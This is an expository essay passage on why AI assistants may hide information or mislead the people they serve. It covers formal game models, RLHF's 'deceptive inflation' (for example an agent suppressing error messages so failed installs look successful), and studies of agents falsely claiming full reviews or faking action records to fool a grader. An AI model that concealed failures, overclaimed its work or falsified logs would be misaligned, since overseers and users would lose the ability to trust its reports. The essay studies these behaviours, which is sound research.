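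The package filter was harmless at the policy level because it passed on something the assistant knew, but the false display passes on no information. If the four possible pairs of nodes (GPU and CPU in either order, Intel and AMD in either order) are equally likely and the assistant falsifies every display of two CPU nodes, half the GPU nodes it offers her don't exist.

With free communication in both directions, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at either level and the human acts naively and takes her observations at face value. Messages don't affect her immediate reward, so even a naive human can send a truthful one. Her messages replace the false display, and the assistant's messages replace the filter. In the cluster example, talking also avoids the half-point loss. However, Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make many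 decisions, where constant questions would be a burden. If answering lowers her reward by more than 0.5, the false display is again the better option.

A robot can also learn her preferences from real choices. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have robots steer people towards situations where their next move shows what they are after. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both begin by mixing batter, so watching them mix it is uninformative. The robot scores each state s by how much the likely next actions differ between goals:

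$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D(\bar\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \bar\pi_j(\cdot \mid s))$$

where π̄_i is the distribution of the person's next action if she has goal i, and D measures the difference between two distributions. The robot plans several steps ahead, balancing progress on the task against reaching a state with a high score. In a cooking task, it worked out people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. For the cluster, the equivalent would be to wait for a real choice between a GPU node and a CPU node. Ghose and colleagues also used the method in hide-and-seek, where it helped a robot catch the person sooner, so an assistant's interest in what someone wants isn't evidence that it means to help her.

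### Errors that depend on the stakes

The other new reason for interference is human error. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model called *Boltzmann rationality*, in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × its expected reward). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. With two options whose expected rewards differ by Δ, the human picks the better one with probability

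$$P(\text{better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

In one example, the human has to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7. All four combinations of which flag is better and how much it is worth are equally likely. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives both values exactly, or a short summary that only identifies the better flag. A human who never made mistakes would get 4 on average with either the manual page or the summary.

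At β = 1, the summary gives her a choice between an expected 4 and 0:

$$4 \times \frac{e^4}{e^4 + 1} \approx 3.93$$

The full page gives her a choice between 7 and 0 half the time, and between 1 and 0 otherwise:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(7 \times \frac{e^7}{e^7+1}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 \times \frac{e}{e+1}\right) \approx 3.86$$

She chooses wrongly about 2% of the time with the summary. With the full page, she almost never errs when the difference is 7, but she errs 27% of the time when it is 1. The assistant does better by hiding the size of the difference, even though neither player has private information here. The usual argument that information can't hurt a single decision-maker assumes she can ignore it, which a Boltzmann-rational human can't do. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant, so for any β there is a game in which the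 assistant's best policy interferes.

The direction of the incentive depends on β, as the same sums show for other values:

| β | Full page | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.3 | 3.41 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The full page and the summary give her the same expected reward at a β of about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in a single decision, more information never lowers the expected reward of someone whose choices are close enough to random. Near β = 0, her expected reward rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the options' values. Averaged over the possible cases, this variance is 6.25 with the full page and 4 with the summary. Hiding information helps a sufficiently reliable chooser if the information only concerns how much better the best option is. (The formal statement of this result has the inequality reversed, but the proof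 establishes this direction.) In this example, hiding the page raises a reliable reader's expected reward by at most about 0.09, but can lower a less reliable reader's by 0.34.

### Would another model of error give the same answer?

The result comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by describing the manual page as long and easy to misread, but the formula doesn't include length. The human would make just as many errors with a single line reading "flag 1 is better by 1" as with the full page, and a fifty-page document that only identified the better flag would work as well as the summary. If she erred at a fixed rate whatever the stakes, both pages would be equally good. If long documents made her err more often, the summary would be better for the reason the example suggests.

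*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the Boltzmann assumption by deriving it as the model that assumes the least about a person beyond her achieving a satisfactory average reward. Researchers have also used it to explain how people bet and which parts of adverts they look at, according to *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

The Boltzmann-rational model does less well with consistent mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. A robot that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational wrongly concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more to her. In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that estimating β for each person worked better than assuming β = 1, but that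 no value of β could capture some systematic biases. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a model that allows for such biases and predicted people's behaviour better in experiments. These errors affect what an assistant chooses to hide. If it assumes β = 1 when the true value is 0.3, it hides the manual page expecting to gain 0.07 but loses 0.33.

*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) instead assumes that attention takes effort and that the reader decides how much to give. It studies a well-meaning sender who cares how good the reader's decision is but not how much effort it takes, like a teacher who wants a student to do well in an exam. Full disclosure is always best when there are only two possible states of the world, but with three or more, the sender may do better by withholding some information so that the reader concentrates on what matters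 most.

To apply their cost of attention to the manual page, which has four possible states, suppose the reader's cost is twice the squared distance between her probabilities before and after reading. With the full page, she takes enough care to be right every time when the difference is 7, but only 75% of the time when it is 1, and her choices earn 3.875. With the summary, she is always right and earns 4. Hiding the size of the difference thus improves her decisions in this model too, again because with the full page she takes less care when little is at stake.

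Reading information also takes time. In the early 1990s, NASA's Mission Control introduced software to help engineers monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes how such a system can decide what to display. Its influence diagram treats the operator's decision as a chance variable that depends on what she sees, much as fixing the human's policy does in a causal game. Extra data are worth displaying if the expected improvement in her action outweighs the harm from the delay while she reads. Under this model, even a perfect reasoner can benefit from a shorter display.

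There is less evidence from people. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work. In the closest experiment, reported in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing a forest fire. At each step, an AI agent rated the burning tiles, and the player could put out only those with ratings close to the best. At the best setting, players did about 30% better than players with a free choice, and about 2% better than the AI agent alone. This shows that narrowing people's options can help them in one simple game, but it provides little evidence about hiding information, because the forbidden tiles were faded but still visible.

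### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game that combines human error with private information. The human chooses one of five products. Each has two attributes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the sum of the two attributes is the product's value to both players. The human sees only the first attribute, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some of the products. The assistant can't tell her what it sees, but it can hide products from her. She then makes a Boltzmann choice based on the first attributes of the remaining products.

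The simulated assistant always hides a fixed number of products, from none to four. Its best policy is to hide those with the lowest second attributes, counting any it hasn't seen as 0.5. Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials to estimate the payoffs. They varied β from 0.01 to 100 while the assistant saw two attributes, and separately varied the number of attributes it saw from zero to five.

At β = 0.01, the assistant does best by hiding four products, in effect choosing for her. This is true even though it has seen only two attributes and she has seen five, because she makes almost no use of what she has seen. At higher values of β, hiding a product also has a downside, because it might be the one she would like best. The assistant gains more from hiding products when it sees more attributes, and it should hide none if it sees no attributes.

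The limiting cases can be calculated exactly. "Random" below means β close to 0, and "reliable" means a human who always picks the best first attribute they can see.

| Products hidden | Random, assistant sees 2 | Reliable, assistant sees 0 | Reliable, assistant sees 2 | Reliable, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
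| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

When the human is reliable, an assistant that sees two attributes should hide just one product, which gains it only about 0.02. Even an assistant that sees all five attributes does no better by choosing for her than by hiding nothing.

### The objection from autonomy

The human gets more of what she wants in all of these examples, so her grounds for complaint are not obvious. The cluster example is the hardest to defend because the false display shows her a node that doesn't exist and works by getting her to act on that falsehood. The package filter and the manual summary leave things out, but everything they show her is true. Someone who values running her own affairs could object that the assistant used her choice as a test without asking, even if its later decision was good.

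One reply is that the game can account for this objection by subtracting an amount w from her utility when she is misled. The false display is then worthwhile only when w is below 4.5. But the assistant would have to know w. In the example, it is unsure which nodes she prefers, but the game includes no uncertainty about whether she minds being misled. And if she has a right to an honest display, not just a preference for one, no gain on the later decision makes up for misleading her.

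The attention model raises a similar problem without any falsehood. The reader's payoff, minus the cost of her attention, is 3.56 with the full page and 3.50 with the summary, so by her own accounting she would rather have the full page. The summary improves her decisions, but only by inducing her to take more care than she thinks the decision deserves. Lipnowski and colleagues list "paternalistic information design" among their paper's keywords.

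Emmons and colleagues recommend disclosure, which answers the objection better for summaries than for false nodes. A summary works just as well when she knows that it is a summary and can open the full page. The NASA software, for example, gave engineers manual access to all its data, whatever it displayed. But if the assistant tells her at the time that a node is fake, it is asking her which type she prefers, which is the interruption the fake node was meant to avoid. She could instead agree in advance that some of the options she sees will be tests, so that she knows how often the assistant misleads her but not on which occasions.

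## How does training on human feedback come to reward hiding?

Emmons and colleagues assume that the assistant already shares the human's reward function, but developers usually have to infer what people want from the judgements they make. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), evaluators compare pairs of a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict which output they prefer, and developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Evaluators who see only part of what the model did can judge only that part. Training can therefore produce an agent like the one in the installation example, which gains from approval whether or not the software works. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the mathematics of how this happens.

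### From comparisons to a reward

Let s be the full sequence of states in one attempt at a task, and G(s) its *return*, meaning its total reward to the human. If the evaluator sees everything and is Boltzmann-rational, her chance of preferring s to another sequence s′ depends on the difference G(s) − G(s′). A learner can invert the Boltzmann formula to calculate this difference from how often she prefers one to the other. Enough comparisons therefore determine G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

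Now suppose she sees only some observations O(s), such as a log, and has to guess the rest. Lang and colleagues collect her guesses in a *belief matrix* **B**. It has a row for each possible sequence of observations o and a column for each sequence of states s, and each entry B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o. The return she expects is then

$$(\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

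Her choices now depend on differences in this expected return. Standard RLHF still runs the original formula backwards, as if she had seen everything, so it recovers the *observation return*

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = (\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(O(s))$$

which scores each attempt by how good it looks to her. Training should maximise J(π), the average of G over the attempts that a policy π produces. Instead it maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove this for unlimited comparisons and for observations that depend on the state without any randomness. (With random observations, running the formula backwards no longer gives exactly this result.) The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

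In a causal influence diagram of this set-up, as in the installation example, every path from the true state to the agent's reward passes through what the evaluator sees.

### Overestimates and underestimates

An attempt can look better or worse to the evaluator than it is. Lang and colleagues define its *overestimation error* and *underestimation error* as

$$E^{+}(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

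and write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for the averages under a policy. They then define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy π with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*. π has a higher Ē⁺ than the reference policy, and a higher J_obs.
- *Overjustification*. π has a lower Ē⁻ than the reference policy, but a lower J.

Overjustification means giving up too much to make the evaluator's picture more accurate. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

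Their main theorem also assumes that observations are deterministic. Under this assumption, a policy that maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy that does not maximise J_obs.

The proof is short. For any single attempt, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, so for any policy

$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

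The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. Since this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, the selected policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the optimal one.

The theorem applies only when RLHF has selected a suboptimal policy, and it does not show how large the loss is. A policy can look better than it is and still be the best one available.

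### Hiding error messages

In the first of their two main examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA. Installing the drivers is worth 1. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds, which happens with probability p, and −5 if it fails. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which suppresses error messages but not success messages. A hidden failure adds −5 − r, where r is how much the human minds the hiding itself.

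If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, either the agent stopped after the drivers or it hid a failure. The evaluator assigns probability p_hide to the hidden failure. The table shows the returns for p = 0.5 and r = 1.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return | How it looks if p_hide = 0.5 | How it looks if p_hide = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
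| Installs CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

With p_hide = 0.5, RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates that policy's return by 1.5 on average but correctly estimates the return of an agent with normal logging.

The switch comes where a missing message looks as bad as a visible failure. The visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, and an attempt with a missing message looks worth 1 − p_hide(5 + r). Hiding therefore looks better when

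$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

For r = 1, the threshold is 5/6. If she doesn't mind the hiding itself (r = 0), hiding keeps its advantage unless she is certain, but a little suspicion removes that advantage if she minds it a great deal.

However, suspicion helps only when CUDA is worth attempting, which means p is above 1/3. At p = 0.1, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. RLHF never selects that policy, however suspicious the evaluator is. If an agent tries to install CUDA with errors suppressed, a failure leaves the same log as stopping, and a success leaves a better-looking one. If p_hide is below 5/6, RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors, whose true return is −3.4. If p_hide is above 5/6, it selects an attempt with normal logging, for a return of −2.5. This second policy is an example of overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation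 that will probably fail only to show that it isn't hiding anything.

The working definition of an incentive to keep a human uninformed doesn't cover the agent's suppression of error messages. The agent decides whether to suppress errors before it knows the outcome. Someone who knew it had suppressed them could infer failure from a missing message, so the log is no less informative in Blackwell's sense. The evaluator misinterprets the log because she doesn't know which command the agent ran.

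### Verbose logs

In the other example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. This time the default is to log only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. A verbose option also logs successes, but it produces a long log that the human would rather not read. Relative to stopping after Python, the payoff is 5 for a success with default logging, 5 − r for a success with verbose logging, and −1 for a failure, where r is the penalty for the long log.

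If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the evaluator believes with probability p_default that the agent installed it quietly, and otherwise that the agent stopped. Again with p = 0.5 and r = 1:

| After installing Python, the agent | True return | How it looks if p_default = 0.9 | How it looks if p_default = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
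| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator gives credit for work that the agent never did, so RLHF selects the policy that stops. A distrustful one gets a log she didn't want. The learned policy switches from verbose logging to stopping when p_default exceeds

$$\frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5}$$

which is 0.3 here. No level of trust leads to default logging, the best policy, because stopping looks exactly like a quiet success and carries no risk of a visible error.

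Stopping at p_default = 0.9 counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, although the name "overjustification" fits badly because the agent justifies nothing. With default logging, the evaluator would slightly underestimate the successes, by 0.25 on average. An agent that never attempts the installation removes this error and lowers the true return, and overjustification requires only these two effects.

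The evaluator can't always solve the problem by answering the comparisons differently. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best action usually leads to an outcome that looks the same as the outcome of a worse action, and occasionally to a third outcome that looks different. Whatever she answers, the learned reward gives the same score to the two outcomes that look the same. If that score is higher than the third outcome's, training selects the worse action, because it never leads to the third outcome. If it is lower, training selects an action that leads directly to the third outcome.

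### The experiments

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions with a simulated evaluator. They used 113,400 training updates to fit a reward to the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct attempts, then computed the best policy for that reward. Within each setting, all ten runs produced the same policy.

They tried four settings, all with r = 1, and standard RLHF missed the best policy in every one:

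| Task | p | Evaluator's belief | Policy that RLHF learned | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | p_hide = 0.5 | Install and suppress errors | 1.5 |
| CUDA | 0.1 | p_hide = 0.9 | Install with normal logging | 0 |
| NumPy | 0.5 | p_default = 0.9 | Stop after Python | 4.5 |
| NumPy | 0.5 | p_default = 0.1 | Install with verbose logging | 0 |

A corrected form of RLHF that models what the evaluator can see found the best policy in three of the four.

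Further experiments varied the penalty and the evaluator's belief at p = 0.5. In the CUDA task, the learned policy always switched where the formula predicted. In the NumPy task, it did so in all but four cases, where it used verbose logging although the formula predicted stopping. These experiments confirm the algebra, but they involve no people or language models.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

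The gap between J_obs and J disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows both the agent's policy and how the environment works. Her beliefs are then calibrated, as in Emmons and colleagues' result about known policies, so her estimates of the return are correct on average. She wouldn't need a log, because she could calculate the policy's expected return directly.

In the CUDA example, suppose the human knows that the agent always suppresses errors. A missing message then always means a hidden failure, so p_hide is 1 and she correctly estimates the policy's return as 3. If she instead knows that the agent always stops after installing the drivers, p_hide is 0 and her estimate is 1, which is also correct. She needs opposite beliefs about the two agents after seeing the same log, but the belief matrix has only one row for that log, so it can't represent both.

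Lang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the evaluator knows the policy. She judges individual outputs, usually without knowing how the model chooses what to show her. She also makes her judgements before the policy they will produce exists. Training may then make hidden failures more common, but the reward model keeps scoring a missing message as it did before. Collecting new comparisons from the updated model helps only if she can find out about the hidden failures.

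### A definition without intention

Deceptive inflation depends only on the evaluator's errors and the policy's score. The agent doesn't need to have beliefs about the evaluator or plan to mislead her. Lang and colleagues base the term on an existing definition of deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, and they take that goal to be a higher J_obs.

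*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), also defines deception without requiring intention. It counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's, responds rationally to that belief, and thereby benefits or could benefit the sender. Unlike deceptive inflation, this definition still requires the sender to have something like a belief.

As a result, deceptive inflation covers behaviour that people might hesitate to call deception. The agent that stops after Python suppresses nothing, and its log is accurate. Its score is still inflated, because the evaluator assumes that anything the log leaves out went well. Deciding whether such an agent intends her to be mistaken requires a separate definition of intention.

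### What language models report about their work

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of the effect in language models. Lang and colleagues cite it as evidence that behaviour like deceptive inflation emerges when evaluators have partial observations or limited time. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that RLHF can make models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more correct.

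Newer studies look at agents that work alone for long periods and then report what they did. Lang and colleagues' model doesn't include agents that report on their own work, but such a report has the same role as the log because it is often all the user sees.

Developers now track misreporting by their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards (the safety documents released with a model) for the Claude 5 models. It also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to, without checking them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work by GPT-5.6. In an outside analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes.

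To measure how often agents leave out unwelcome facts, Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service. All the files fitted within each model's context window. Neutral prompts asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The researchers checked the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. A language model judged what the agent claimed about coverage in its final report.

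Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The table shows what they reported in those incomplete runs, for four of the models and for all twelve together.

| Model | Disclosed the gap | Left it out | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15% | 22% | 63% |
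| All twelve models | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Like the agent that stops after Python, Grok-4.6 mostly did not mention the gap. The other three more often claimed to have done a full review when they had not.

The reports often concealed real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

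The rates come from five demanding scenarios, which the researchers developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the figures shouldn't be taken as rates for everyday work.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) collects similar findings about agents that do scientific research. In one benchmark, coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. The paper also warns that nearly all such evidence relies on expert review or on a single language model acting as judge. Smyth and colleagues' classification of the reports shares this weakness, though their coverage measurements do not.

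### Is the feedback responsible?

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have produced these reports. The evaluators may have been unable to distinguish finished work from a convincing claim, as in Lang and colleagues' theory. In that case, training would have penalised honest disclosures. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. There would then have been no false claims to penalise, even if the evaluators saw everything. The study doesn't test either explanation.

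Some evidence favours the first. OpenAI's model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported that it reduced these claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, and in 93.6% they either claimed one or didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Nobody has measured what these models would have done without the remedy, so these figures don't show that it failed.

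In one case, agents also tried to control what a grader would see. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that the agents expected the scorer to inspect the records of their actions and tested ways of falsifying those records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The case does not show that human feedback taught the agents to do this.

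Other experiments suggest that much misreporting depends on the situation. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed and the model could see the failure. Under ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the responses falsely claimed success. The first three models tested made false claims in 85% of the tasks where the user insisted on a choice, and also often made them where the user pressed them to conceal the failure. With neutral requests, the rate was close to zero. The tasks differed along with the requests, so the wording may not be the only cause.

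A plain instruction to be transparent reduced the overall rate to 9.3%. It fell to 0.8% when Zhu and colleagues required the model to list the task's status, the evidence, any limitation and the next action. They don't report having a second person check the labels.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents invented a result or an excuse for not giving one between 10% and 25% of the time. The prompt made some difference, but the biggest factor was whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Agents that were told of the failure reported it honestly.

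In the file reviews, a skipped file produced no error message, so the agents had to notice the gap themselves. Some of the missing disclosures may therefore be oversights. Oversight is a less likely explanation for agents that had read less than a tenth of the material, yet they claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

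## When does an agent intend that a human stay uninformed?

An agent that leaves a skipped file out of its report may have overlooked the file or may have omitted it to get the report approved. To call the second case deception, we need a definition of intention that applies to a machine. Machine-learning researchers often avoid the word "intention", but Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition based on the agent's reasons for choosing one policy over another.

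### Means and side effects

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would serve it at least as well, were that other action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him and the garage 60, so the fire leaves him 40 better off. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would gain 100 by leaving the garage alone, so he intends the payment. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would gain nothing by leaving the garage alone and would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy her car.

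An agent also intends the steps it takes towards its goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, run the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off. If one of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so it intends all three. Ward and colleagues take this requirement, called *means-end consistency*, from Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). Ashton also requires an intended result to be foreseeable, but it doesn't have to be likely. If it did, people could commit long-shot crimes without intending them.

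The rough version of the test fails when an agent acts for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. With only one of these benefits she would rather keep the money, so no single benefit passes the test. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the test to sets of outcomes and require that no smaller set passes. The charity also sends Alice a newsletter, but she doesn't intend to get it, because the set passes without it.

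The definition of intent needs another refinement to handle chance. For example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. He intends them to go east only when the mines are in the east. If a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine happens to pick the fatal direction, he doesn't intend that outcome, because it would have happened whatever he sent.

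### The inequality

The formal definition uses a SCIM that represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Let π be the agent's policy and REF(π) a set of *reference policies* that it could have followed instead. A *setting* ε fixes all the exogenous variables. The agent *intentionally causes* the value that a variable Z takes in setting ε if there is a set of variables **Y** that includes Z, and for each variable Y in **Y** a set of settings w^Y, with ε in w^Z, such that some π̂ in REF(π) satisfies

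$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\!\left[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid \mathbf{W}}}\right]$$

The left-hand side is the expected utility of the agent's policy π. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the reference policy if the variables in **Y** kept the values they have under π in the chosen settings **W** and behaved normally in all others. The last condition, minimality, requires that no proper subset of the variables or of their settings satisfy the inequality.

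The installation example at p = 0.8 has two settings, "works" and "broken". Suppose the human is lenient and the agent hides only the logs of broken installations, which gives the agent a utility of 1. We take "always show" as the reference policy.

| Held fixed while the agent shows every log | Agent's expected utility | As good as hiding? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | No |
| Approval of working installations | 0.8 | No |
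| Approval of broken installations | 1 | Yes |
| Blank logs for broken installations | 1 | Yes |
| The human's loss of 2 on broken installations | 0.8 | No |

When the installation is broken, the agent intends the human to approve it and intends the blank log as a means to that approval. It doesn't intend her to approve working installations, because she would approve those anyway. An agent that hides every log also gets 1, and it too intends the blank log only when the installation is broken.

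With the strict human, the agent gets 0.8 whether it always shows the log or hides the broken ones. The inequality then holds without fixing any variables, so an agent that hides those logs intends neither what happens to the log nor her decision.

Whether we find an intention depends on the reference policy. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the reference is having no job, he intends both effects, but if it is another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. Similarly, the comparison for our agent has to include a policy that shows the broken logs. If the only alternative to hiding them were hiding every log, the agent would have no reason to prefer its own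 policy, and we would find no intention.

### What it repairs

The inequality adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. They first use much the same comparison to define what it means to intend to *affect* a variable. An agent then intends to *bring about* a particular value of the variable if it intends to affect the variable, the value is possible under its action, and no other possible value would be better for the agent.

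Ward and colleagues keep the first part but object to the requirement that the outcome be the best possible. A recommender might show addictive videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest reward, but it can't make her fall asleep. Under the older definition, the recommender intends her to "watch" by sleeping and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that its videos cause, while the new definition implies the opposite in both cases.

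Ward and colleagues prove that an agent that intentionally causes an outcome must believe that its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome. If the outcome would be the same in a given setting under every policy, the agent can't intend it there. This is why the agent in the installation example doesn't intend the approval of working installations. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition doesn't restrict intent by setting, so it would count approval as intended, including approvals that the lenient human would have given anyway.

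They themselves had some doubts about the best-outcome condition. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win $5,000,000, but it sounds odd to say that he intends to.

Both definitions depend on which variables the modeller includes. In the "loop" version of the trolley problem, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it stops because it hits a man. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person also intends his death.

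The definition gives a less intuitive result in another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples. A student values good grades at 10 and a job at 10, studying lowers her utility by 1, and good grades lead to the job. She would stop studying if good grades were guaranteed, because she would then get the job too, but not if only the job were guaranteed, because she would lose the grades. The smallest set that passes therefore contains only the grades, so the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job.

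The same thing can happen with the log. Suppose the agent also gets a bonus of 0.1 whenever the log is blank. If the installation is broken, hiding now gives a reward of 1.1. Showing the log gives only 1 if approval is guaranteed, but 1.1 if a blank log is guaranteed. The agent then intends the blank log but not the approval, although most of its reward comes from the approval. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle the student example by adding a variable for the satisfaction she gets from good grades, and adding a variable for the bonus works the same way. Showing the log then gives as much reward as hiding it only if both the bonus and the approval are guaranteed, so the agent intends both.

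### Foreseen harm

The human's loss of 2 is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. The law doesn't always excuse side effects. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if the bomb explodes. In England and Wales, a jury may find the intention required for murder if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant appreciated this. Lawyers call this kind of intention *oblique intent*.

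Ashton's formal version counts a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds some threshold, given either the action or the success of what the agent directly intended. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the owner's plan can't succeed unless the passengers die. It also covers the installation, because if the human approves a broken installation, as the agent intends, she is certain to lose 2.

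Once we know what the agent directly intends, oblique intent depends only on probabilities, whereas direct intent also depends on the agent's utility in situations that may never arise. Ashton doubts, for instance, that a bomber's utility function should have to cover an insurance payment for a plane that didn't explode. The installation example has a similar impossible case, in which the agent shows the log but the log is blank. We can infer the utility in that case from the graph, because the agent's reward depends only on the human's decision. For a real system, the modeller has to specify the utility in such cases.

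### The same paths as a control incentive

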